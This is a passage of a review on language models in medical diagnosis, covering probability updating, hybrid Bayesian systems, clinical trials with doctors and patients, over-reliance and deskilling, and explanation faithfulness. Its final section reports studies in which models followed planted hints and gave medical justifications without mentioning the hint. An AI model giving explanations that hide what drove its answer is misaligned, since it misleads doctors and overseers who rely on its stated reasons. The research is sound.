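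PcMed Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step may make it less flexible, because the reasoning models gave the most extreme answers. But o3, which is also a reasoning model, ranked first. The expert panels are an imperfect standard too, since doctors also misjudge probabilities. A model could disagree with a panel about how much an estimate should change and be right, but changing an estimate because of an irrelevant fact is hard to defend.

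In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) measured the revisions in percentage points. They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At several points in each stay, the model estimated the chance that the patient would need one within 24 hours. When they also gave the model its previous estimate, its error grew in 46% of the later assessments and shrank in 30%.

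The researchers then changed one thing at a time. Worse breathing measurements raised the estimate in at least 97% of cases, by an average of 16 points for a slight change and 45 for a severe one. Matching improvements lowered it by 12 and 26 points. The model therefore usually moved its estimate in the right direction, and moved it further for stronger evidence, but it responded more to worsening than to improvement. For moderate and severe changes, this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much room the estimate had to rise or fall. Unlike McCoy's models, this one hardly reacted to uninformative additions, perhaps because exam questions use irrelevant facts that look relevant.

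In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the previous estimate, from 10% to 90%. The model's new estimate rose by 26 points. They regard this as a fault, since nothing about the patient had changed. However, an earlier estimate can stand for evidence that is no longer in view, and Bayes' rule would then give it more influence than the model did. For example, new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises a prior of 10% to 50% and a prior of 90% to 99%, a difference of 49 points. The model was influenced by the old figure but did not use it as a prior. In a hospital, the danger is that a model's early mistake would distort its later estimates.

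The main model in these experiments, Qwen3-8B, is small and was barely better than guessing at predicting which patients would need a ventilator. Seven other open models also made larger errors when given their previous estimates, but none was close in size to the leading commercial models. Instructions to look at the evidence first, or to avoid anchoring on the old figure, did not solve the problem. A fixed rule that accepted a revision only if the breathing measurements supported it worked better, leaving fewer but more reliable revisions.

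Larger and newer models have a related weakness in choosing which facts to request. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) tested a model on 181 cases that it could diagnose from the complete record. The model started with the patient's initial presentation and requested one fact at a time. After three requests, its diagnosis was right in 33% of cases. The same model was also shown all the facts, but not the diagnosis, and picked the most useful ones in order. After three facts chosen this way, its diagnosis was right in 74% of cases.

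Ling also had the model give probabilities for the possible diagnoses along the way. When the model chose its own questions, the probabilities changed by nearly as much in total over the first three steps as when it had the selected facts. But the probability of the correct diagnosis rose by only 8 points, against 30 with the selected facts, because much of the change moved probability from one wrong disease to another.

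The models could use a decisive fact once they had it, but they mostly failed to request it. When Ling added the most useful missing fact to a case with a wrong diagnosis, the model corrected its diagnosis 39 percentage points more often than when he added a different fact from the same case. A quarter of the models' requests were for information they had already been given, a mistake that a program with a checklist of completed tests cannot make. Ling accepts that the comparison sets a high standard, because no doctor can choose questions after seeing the answers. The gap appeared with all four models he tried on a shared set of 59 cases, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, though for one of them it could have been due to chance.

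Outside medicine, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise their beliefs during a conversation. It also concluded that current models could make complex updates with suitable tools.

### How far word counts can go

None of these tests shows how a model reaches a diagnosis when it isn't asked for a percentage. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) approached that question indirectly by comparing language models' answers with those of a very simple probabilistic program, which they built from the kind of text the models train on.

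They used 719 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, each with five possible diagnoses. GPT-4o first reduced each question to five short clinical concepts, such as "double vision" or "drooping eyelid", and marked whether the patient had them. The program then searched a huge collection of text. It counted how often each diagnosis appeared, C(d), and how often it appeared near each concept, C(d, xᵢ), where "near" meant within 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It chose the diagnosis with the highest score:

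S(d) = Σ log(C(d, xᵢ) + δ) − (k − 1) × log(C(d) + δ)

Here k is the number of concepts the patient has, and δ is 0.001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. This is naive Bayes, the method of Warner and de Dombal, with counts of words in place of counts of patients. The prior is the diagnosis's share of the text, and the probability of a concept given the diagnosis is the fraction of the diagnosis's appearances that are near that concept. Multiplying the prior by k such fractions leaves C(d) in the denominator k − 1 times, which gives the second term.

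Suppose disease A appears 1,000 times, 100 of them near the first concept and 50 near the second. Disease B appears 10,000 times, 200 of them near the first concept and 100 near the second. Ignoring δ, A scores 100 × 50 / 1,000 = 5 and B scores 200 × 100 / 10,000 = 2. A scores higher even though B appears more often near both concepts, because the formula divides by each disease's total number of appearances. The prior measures how much people write about a disease, which can be very different from how many patients have it.

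Jia and colleagues paired each collection of text with a language model. OLMo's developers trained it on Dolma, and RedPajama is an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training text. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Text | Word counts | Language model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 46.7% | 44.1% (OLMo 7B) | 47.3% |
| RedPajama | 44.5% | 47.0% (LLaMA 65B) | 50.8% |

The language models and the word counts had similar scores but mostly got different questions right. OLMo and the Dolma counts were both correct on 24.8% of the questions, compared with the 20.6% expected if their correct answers were unrelated. Only the counts were correct on another 21.9%, and only OLMo on 19.3%. Two programs using the same method on the same text should overlap much more. Word statistics are enough to answer nearly half of these questions, but this result gives little support to the idea that OLMo answered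 them by counting clues.

The combined method kept the language model's answer if it was among the program's top three and otherwise used the program's first choice. The gain was statistically significant only for LLaMA. At least one of OLMo and the Dolma counts was right on 66% of the questions, so a better way of choosing between them could have improved on the counts by far more than the 0.6 points this rule added. Agreement between the two was a useful sign that an answer was correct. They agreed on 38% of the questions and were right on 65% of those.

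The counts lead to overconfidence, a long-standing problem. One question describes a woman with double vision, a drooping eyelid and weakness that gets worse with exercise. The program correctly chose myasthenia gravis, a disease of the connection between nerves and muscles, with scores that correspond to a probability of about 98%. But three of the five concepts were "muscle weakness", "diminished motor strength" and "difficulty climbing stairs", which are largely the same observation. The program was more than 99% certain on 27% of the questions, but it was right on only 59% of those.

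OLMo 7B and LLaMA 65B were already weak models when Jia and colleagues tested them. Peter Brodeur, a first author of the o1 study, says in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) that current models consistently score close to 100% on multiple-choice tests. Counting words could account for at most about half of that score. The program also relied on GPT-4o, a much stronger model than OLMo or LLaMA, to read the questions. When a weaker model read them, the Dolma score fell to 44.0%.

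### Combining language models with older programs

If language models read well but handle probabilities erratically, they could read the doctor's notes and leave the weighing of evidence to another program. DXplain would suit this arrangement because it accepts only terms from its own vocabulary. The language model would pick out the findings and translate each into DXplain's term, such as a high or normal result for a blood test. DXplain would then score its diseases as usual.

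*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with GPT-4 and Gemini on 36 cases. Six physicians marked the findings, three to a case, and two of DXplain's developers translated them into its vocabulary. In a sample of the cases, all three physicians agreed on 91% of the findings when they marked everything, but on 20% when they marked only those relevant to the diagnosis. DXplain did not need this selection. With laboratory results included, it listed the right disease in 26 cases when given every finding and in 23 when given only the relevant ones. A language model could therefore pass on every finding without judging relevance, on which the physicians often disagreed. Feldman and colleagues report that their preliminary work suggests a model can extract and translate findings reliably, but they give no figures.

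Their results also show that combining the two kinds of program could find more diagnoses. Across the versions of each case that they tried, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 27 of the 36 cases, and at least one of the language models listed it in six of the other nine. Together they found 33, although a doctor would have had to read three lists of 25 diseases. Better extraction would not have prevented all of DXplain's failures. In one case, its profile of a disease lacked the decisive finding. In another, it counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Feldman and colleagues suggest asking a language model to justify the diagnoses that DXplain missed, so that editors can find such errors.

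*MoBayes* (2026) describes a similar division for a program that interviews patients. The language model turns each reply into a finding and a level of confidence. A separate naive Bayes module updates the probabilities of the diseases and selects the question expected to reduce the uncertainty most. If a patient only thinks she had a fever, the module moves the probabilities of that answer towards a neutral value. Suppose fever occurs in 80% of patients with one disease and 20% with another, so that a firm yes multiplies the odds by 4. With a confidence of one half and a neutral value of 50%, the figures become 65% and 35%, and the answer multiplies the odds by only about 1.9. MYCIN similarly multiplied a rule's certainty factor by the doctor's.

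In these designs the language model first makes the categorical judgment of whether the patient has a finding, and the other program keeps the list of diseases and weighs them. *MedClarify* (2026) gives the language model more to do because its diseases do not come from a fixed knowledge base. The program keeps a probability for each candidate diagnosis, asks the patient a question, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities from the reply. It updates them explicitly because simply adding the reply to the case and asking the model again can produce inconsistent rankings from one turn to the next.

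A language model could also estimate the probabilities in a Bayesian network. A specialist or the model would draw the links, and an ordinary algorithm would do the calculation. Jia and colleagues cite recent work of this kind. This approach avoids the long questioning of an expert that Pathfinder needed, but errors in the model's estimates would affect the network's results even if the calculation is correct. GPT-4's 72% for pneumonia, for example, would be a poor prior, so the estimates would need checking against patient records.

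Overlapping findings remain a problem when the calculation assumes independence. *BayesPath* (2026), which applies Bayesian updating to a program that examines tissue slides one region at a time, notes that views of the same slide are not independent. One remedy is to give each observation less weight, for instance by using the square root of its likelihood ratio. A loud heart murmur and its thrill, each with a ratio of 4, would then multiply the odds by 2 × 2 = 4, as a single finding should. But the correction would also multiply the odds by only 4 for two independent findings with the same ratios, when the correct factor is 16.

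## Trials with doctors and patients, 2024 to 2026

How much a language model helps a doctor depends on whether the doctor notices its mistakes and uses its correct advice, as well as on how well the model weighs evidence. Friedman's 1999 study of QMR and Iliad compared doctors' diagnoses before and after they consulted the programs, but most early tests of language models did not include users. From 2024, researchers ran randomised trials of language models, first with doctors and then with patients.

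### A chatbot beside the usual references

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) recruited 50 American doctors, about half of them still in training, and gave 25 of them access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Everyone could use the internet and their normal reference works, but the control group could not use language models. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases, chosen from the 105 that Berner and colleagues had used in 1994 to compare four diagnostic programs. Nobody had published those cases, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

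For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval -4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt that the researchers had refined in advance.

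The scoring may have favoured the model. Most of the points were for listing evidence and next steps, which a program can write out in full within seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may write down only the main ones. But the doctors in the GPT-4 group could use the same program and still scored far below it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may not have known how to prompt it well. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, nobody tested this or the other proposed explanations, which include doctors sticking to their first idea and dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it.

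GPT-4 helped more with decisions about treatment. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 doctors worked through five cases requiring such decisions. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case.

### Two separate opinions

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4 but instructed it to act as a colleague with its own opinion. The doctor pastes in the whole case, and the doctor and the program each make a diagnosis. The program then lists all the diagnoses in a table, marks whether each came from the doctor, the program or both, and criticises each one. The doctor can question the program before giving final answers. Eric Horvitz worked on both this trial and Goh's.

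Seventy doctors worked through the same six cases, which were scored in the same way. Of these, 27 saw the program's answers before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references and then consulted the program. The first group averaged 85% and the second 82%, compared with 75% for doctors without the program.

The preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) explains that the 75% figure comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors who consulted the program second. Their gain of about 7 points is therefore a before-and-after difference, and some of it may come from a second look at the case, as in Friedman's study. The doctors who saw the program's answers first had made no earlier attempt, so a second look cannot explain their lead of about 10 points.

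Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement since Goh's trial to how they tailored the program for working with doctors, because GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials. This is plausible, but no group in their trial used an ordinary chatbot. Their doctors were also more used to generative AI, with about 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% of Goh's doctors a year earlier.

The program was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but it did not always keep its opinion separate. The researchers checked 58 cases. When the doctor had answered first, the program's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the program had not seen any answers, its list included all three of another doctor's diagnoses in only 3%. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice, as the early Bayesian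 programs did with overlapping findings.

This is a serious fault in a program meant to catch mistakes. *CODEX Digest* (UCSF CODEX, 2026) summarises a separate test of whether 16 models would challenge a wrong diagnosis. The best caught about half of the errors. A simple precaution is to ask the program for its diagnosis before showing it the doctor's.

### Certified software for rheumatic disease

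Prof. Valmed is a language model program for doctors with the European Union's CE mark, which allows its makers to sell it for medical use. In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues tested it with 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. Each doctor diagnosed three patients with rare conditions. One patient, a 61-year-old man with ringing in the ears, hearing loss, joint pain and red eyes, had Cogan syndrome, an inflammation of the eyes and inner ear.

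All the doctors first gave a diagnosis without help, and then half of them consulted the Prof. Valmed software. The other half could use anything except language models, according to the trial's registry entry on Syfrah. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the share of correct first choices rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary resources. Doctors using the software averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others.

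The control group may have had an unusual advantage because the cases came from published reports, and a doctor who searched for the main symptoms might have found the report itself. Even so, the software was not especially accurate. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Prof. Valmed working alone put the right disease first in 33.3% of cases, the same rate as doctors who used it.

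Of the three trials in the table, the first two use a score for the whole written answer and the third uses the share of correct first diagnoses, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| | Doctors without the program | Doctors with the program | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| ALLIANCE trial | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

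Knitza's group had earlier run a similar trial with medical students. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with ordinary resources and the model alone. But they took longer, 505 seconds per case against 287. The students may have gained more because they had more to learn from the model, or because they spent longer with it.

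Some evidence supports the first explanation. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. Blood specialists did better than less experienced doctors at first, but the difference disappeared once everyone had seen the model's list of possible diagnoses.

### The average gain

Trials this small can easily give different answers by chance. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 doctors and found that language models improved the doctors' accuracy by a Hedges' g of 0.20. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation), corrected for small samples. By September 2026 they had extended the analysis to 42 studies and found a g of 0.22 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's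 *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026).

Goh and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 16.2 points when they planned their trial. On that scale, a g of 0.22 is a gain of about 3.6 points, well within their confidence interval. Their trial of 50 doctors was too small to detect an average gain of this size, so it does not conflict with the pooled result.

The results behind this average vary widely between medical fields and between models, and most of the studies used written cases or simulations. The average covers studies from January 2020 onwards, so many of the models are old. Newer models are much more accurate on their own, but doctors would benefit only if they adopted more of the correct suggestions. The time saved in the ALLIANCE trial may not be typical. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled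 three studies that measured time and found no overall saving.

### A conversation before the appointment

The AMIE study tested Google's chat program in a working clinic instead of on written cases. Brodeur and colleagues invited people with urgent appointments at a Boston primary care practice to describe their complaint to AMIE up to five days beforehand. One hundred patients finished the conversation between April and November 2025. AMIE asked about the illness, summarised the patient's account for the patient to correct, and suggested diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

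A doctor watched every conversation by video link and could stop it if there was a risk of harm or if the patient became distressed or asked to stop. No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but in three the supervisor stepped in with a comment, once because AMIE had described a past operation as still to come.

Eight weeks later, three doctors read the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. The final diagnosis was among the first three in 75% of cases and in first place in 56%. Other doctors rated AMIE's lists and those of the treating clinicians without knowing which was which, and found them similar in quality, even though AMIE had not examined anyone or seen the clinic's records. They rated the clinicians' plans for tests and treatment as more practical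 and better value than AMIE's.

However, AMIE may have influenced the diagnoses it was compared with. The clinicians received its suggestions before they saw the patient, and those who had read them said in 57% of surveys that the suggestions had probably or definitely changed what they did. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it depended on a clinician's judgment. AMIE's accuracy remained high among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, which suggests that the effect was limited.

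AMIE also estimated its uncertainty during each conversation. The estimate fell by a similar amount whether AMIE's final list of diagnoses was right or wrong, so a doctor could not have used it to decide which lists to trust.

The patients were a favourable group for a first trial. The clinic's staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints, and anyone who had only a phone to type on. Older patients, who made up more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, were under-represented. The study had no control group, so it could not show whether talking to AMIE led to a better or faster diagnosis. The study is still good evidence that the arrangement is workable under close supervision, and most patients and doctors liked it.

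### Patients on their own

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health do so unsupervised. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a scenario written by doctors, imagined being the patient, named the conditions that might explain it, and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

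When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than people who had no chatbot.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, down from 95% when given the full text, partly because users left out important facts. About half of the users who received a relevant suggestion did not include it in their answer. The models usually suggested more than one condition, and the users lacked the medical knowledge to choose between them. AMIE avoided both problems by asking the questions itself and passing its list to a doctor.

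Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the user. It did much better than the real participants, so simulated patients like those in AgentClinic can make a program look safer than it is. Real patients must also decide what counts as a symptom, a difficulty the trial left out by giving participants a written description of their symptoms to copy from.

The trial used models from 2024. Newer models are more accurate and may ask better questions, but the participants' results were so far below the models' own that improving the models' medical knowledge alone would probably not have closed the gap.

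### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice, see most of the patients. Within six years, Penda repeated much of the history of diagnostic programs. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees for common conditions into its electronic record. Together with other improvements, they raised the share of care that followed national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the trees covered few conditions, and the officers still made many errors in history-taking and diagnosis.

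In February 2024 Penda added a language model that gave feedback when an officer pressed a button. Officers had to suspect that they needed help before using it, as doctors had with QMR. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

The next version, AI Consult, checked every visit without waiting for a request. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis, the program sends the record so far to GPT-4o with a summary of local guidelines. The program then shows a green tick if it finds no problems, a yellow bell that the officer may open, or a red warning that the officer must read before continuing. The officer always makes the final decision.

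Details of timing and wording determined whether the officers could use the program. In an early design, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The program also gave red warnings for gaps in the history that nobody in a busy clinic would have filled, so the team relaxed those checks but kept it strict about missing temperature or blood pressure readings. Penda chose GPT-4o over models that reason for longer because their answers would have come too late to use.

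Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics in 2025. Independent doctors reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group. AI Consult prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. Together, these figures imply that about a third of visits without the program had a diagnostic error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

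The study has two main weaknesses. Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, ran it themselves. The reviewers judged care from the notes, and a program that prompts officers to write fuller notes can make their care look better than it was.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), from Penda and several outside institutions, then ran a randomised trial at Penda's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Three of them, all from Penda, had also worked on the earlier study. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and counted how many of the officers' patients had treatment fail within 14 days, an outcome that does not depend on the notes in the same way. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the program and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

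Adjusting for the clinic and the officer reversed the result, giving 23% lower odds of failure in the AI Consult group. Adjusting for the clinic is sensible because the two groups were spread unevenly between clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the program and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The confidence interval for the adjusted result ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, however, so the trial does not establish a benefit.

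The trial did confirm that the records improved. The odds that reviewers found an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high in the AI Consult group, and the reviewers did not know which officers had the program. The program cost four US cents per patient and did not lengthen the median visit of 11 minutes. However, officers with AI Consult identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes.

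Better diagnoses did not clearly lead to healthier patients. The most likely reason is that most of these patients had infections and other complaints that get better anyway. Only about 2% of treatments failed in each group, so there were few failures to prevent. Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, makes this point in NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

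### Too much trust and too little

Doctors can lose accuracy by accepting a program's wrong suggestion or by rejecting a right one. In Everett's trial, doctors who consulted the program after making their own diagnosis improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues measured over-reliance on AI directly in Pakistan in 2025. They gave six cases to 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, who could choose to read ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Despite their training, these doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who received recommendations without the errors.

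The ALLIANCE trial suggests one reason. Before using Prof. Valmed, doctors rated their confidence at 39% on average and were right 22% of the time. Afterwards, their confidence had risen 18 points to 57% and their accuracy 11 points to 33%. The control group was also overconfident, so the software did not create the problem.

Other doctors trusted the programs too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The program was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but access to it did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. In the Kenyan trial, a panel judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and not at all in 23.2%,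 and the panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6%.

Rajpurkar proposes that the program read the X-rays it is confident about and that doctors read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. This would work if the program's confidence were reliable and doctors knew when they were unsure. But language models' stated probabilities are often unreliable, and AMIE's confidence rose whether or not it was right. In the ALLIANCE trial, doctors' confidence was no more reliable.

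If doctors add errors to the answers of a more accurate program, one option is to let the program work alone. According to epocrates, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that in five kinds of cognitive work, AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors who use AI. They expected it to work unsupervised in some parts of medicine by 2030. Goh's trial supports them, since GPT-4 alone beat the doctors who used it. Everett's trial shows that a different design can remove most of that gap. In the studies Wang and colleagues pooled, doctors with a model did not always do better than the model alone.

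But in every trial where the program did better on its own, it was given a complete, well-written case. In Bean's trial, where ordinary people had to supply the facts, most of the model's advantage disappeared. The medical educator Andrew Parsons, who worked on Goh's trial, argues in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that doctors are still better at deciding what to do about a diagnosis. The ratings of treatment plans in the AMIE study support his view.

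### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on a program for years may become worse at working without it. The trials with written cases could not show this because each doctor took part for only about an hour. The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced a program to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the program, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

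A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. However, the study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from building a differential diagnosis. But just as doctors may lose the habit of searching an image when a program does it for them, they could similarly lose the habit of asking what else might explain a patient's findings.

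The Nairobi clinics provide some evidence of the opposite effect. Over the course of Korom's study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who used it. The officers may have become better clinicians who made fewer mistakes before any warning, or they may have learned what to write to avoid one. A program that comments after the doctor has decided leaves the doctor to think first, unlike one that gives its answer first, as in the better-scoring half of Everett's trial. Giving the program's answer first may therefore be worse for keeping doctors skilled, even if it produces better answers in the short term.

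### How widely doctors use them

Doctors have taken up AI much faster than they took up the older diagnostic programs. A 2026 American Medical Association report found that 72% of clinicians used AI in their practice, up from 38% in an earlier survey, according to the consultancy EY. By contrast, few doctors with free access to Isabel used it regularly.

The figure of 72% covers much more than diagnosis. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) lists programs that draft notes, sort patients' messages, help read mammograms and warn when a hospital patient is getting worse. A doctor who uses AI only to write up a visit counts as a user. UCSF CODEX reports that 42.7% of American medical students in a national survey had used ChatGPT to help generate possible diagnoses, so the next generation of doctors is likely to use it for the same purpose as DXplain and QMR.

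Doctors can choose between general chatbots and products made for medicine, such as OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions with references to journal articles. Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues compared OpenEvidence and a similar tool from UpToDate, a reference work many hospitals subscribe to, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1,000 test items included exam questions and requests for advice with marking criteria written by doctors. All three general models did better than both medical products, and GPT-5 came first.

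That test scored the programs' own answers, with no doctor using them. It did not measure the medical products' main selling point, which is that a doctor can check the reference behind each statement. Prof. Valmed's makers designed it to limit false statements, but it was right in only a third of the ALLIANCE cases. A label such as "certified" or "for clinicians" is therefore a weak guide to whether a program will diagnose better than a general one.

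## Explanation, responsibility and regulation today

Since MYCIN, many designers have assumed that a doctor who can see a program's reasons will notice its mistakes. American law relies on a similar assumption when it exempts some diagnostic software from regulation if the doctor can review the basis of the advice. The assumption is harder to rely on with language models, because their explanations are more fluent than those of any earlier program but may not describe what produced the answer.

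### What each kind of program can show

| Program | What the doctor sees | How it relates to the answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | The rules behind a question or conclusion | The program used those rules | Why a rule is true |
| DXplain | Findings that support a disease or would be unusual in it | The program scored those findings | How the disease causes them, except in a separate description |
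| Pathfinder | How far each possible observation would shift the balance between diseases | The program calculated it from its own probabilities | Why the observation is commoner in one disease |
| Language model | Reasons in ordinary prose, often including causes | Unknown without a test | Any record of how the model weighed the findings |

Doctors using the three older programs had to supply most of the causal explanations themselves. A language model can easily write these. If asked why it suggested endocarditis, it can answer that bacteria have damaged a heart valve and caused the new murmur.

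A language model writes one word at a time, so reasons it writes after an answer cannot have influenced that answer. Reasons it writes before the answer, often called a chain of thought, can influence it but need not.

### Do the stated reasons produce the answer?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led to the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) takes this definition from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who treated faithfulness as a matter of degree. Nobody can judge faithfulness by reading the explanation alone, because a model can give a correct answer with sound reasons that had no effect on that answer. Researchers have to change something, such as a fact in the question, and see what happens to the answer.

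*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The models answered in up to five steps and quoted part of the question as the basis for each step. Blanking out one quoted part at a time changed the answer in only about 10% of cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test on six other models, most of them open. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23% of the time.

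These low figures do not show that the models ignored the other facts. Suppose a Bayesian program is choosing between two equally likely diseases, and each of five independent findings triples the odds in favor of the first. Together the five findings give odds of 243 to 1, and any four give 81 to 1. Deleting any one finding leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so the program would score zero on this test even though it used every finding it listed.

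Bolla and colleagues found that deleting a cited concept changed 40% of wrong answers but only 21% of correct ones, which they call a paradox. They suspect that models often reach correct answers by a shortcut and justify them afterwards. The difference may also arise because questions with plenty of evidence are easier to answer and less affected by the loss of one fact. A model's answers change easily when its confidence is low. Rewording a question without altering its content changed between 10% and 51% of the answers, depending on the model.

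Another of their results is harder to explain this way. Each model answered each question ten times and usually gave the same answer, but two of its lists of key factors shared, on average, only 3% to 13% of their factors. Some of the differences may have been only in wording, but a doctor who asked twice could still get the same diagnosis for apparently different reasons.

Hints provide the clearest evidence because the researchers know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question naming a wrong option as correct, and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. Following a hint can be reasonable, since the user may know something, but it is wrong to present a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint. Doctors give a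 model a similar hint when they tell it which disease they suspect, and in Everett's trial the program often repeated the doctor's own diagnoses.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on exam questions in which they had changed a detail, such as the patient's age or sex, or "acute" to "chronic". They could read the reasoning of 11 models. In 73% of cases the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. Two doctors who checked a sample of the altered questions judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually right. A good reasoner may also leave out a detail that does not matter. But some cases were plainly faults, as when a version of Llama 3.1 went on reasoning about acute mountain sickness after a question about preventing it was changed to the chronic form.

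Xu and colleagues also found that the models were about as accurate when they answered without written reasoning, or continued from reasoning the researchers had corrupted. For these questions, the written reasoning apparently contributed little to accuracy. Most of the models were small, and none of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Researchers also disagree about the measurements. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and another arguing that the result depends on how researchers measure it.

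### Do explanations help clinicians catch mistakes?

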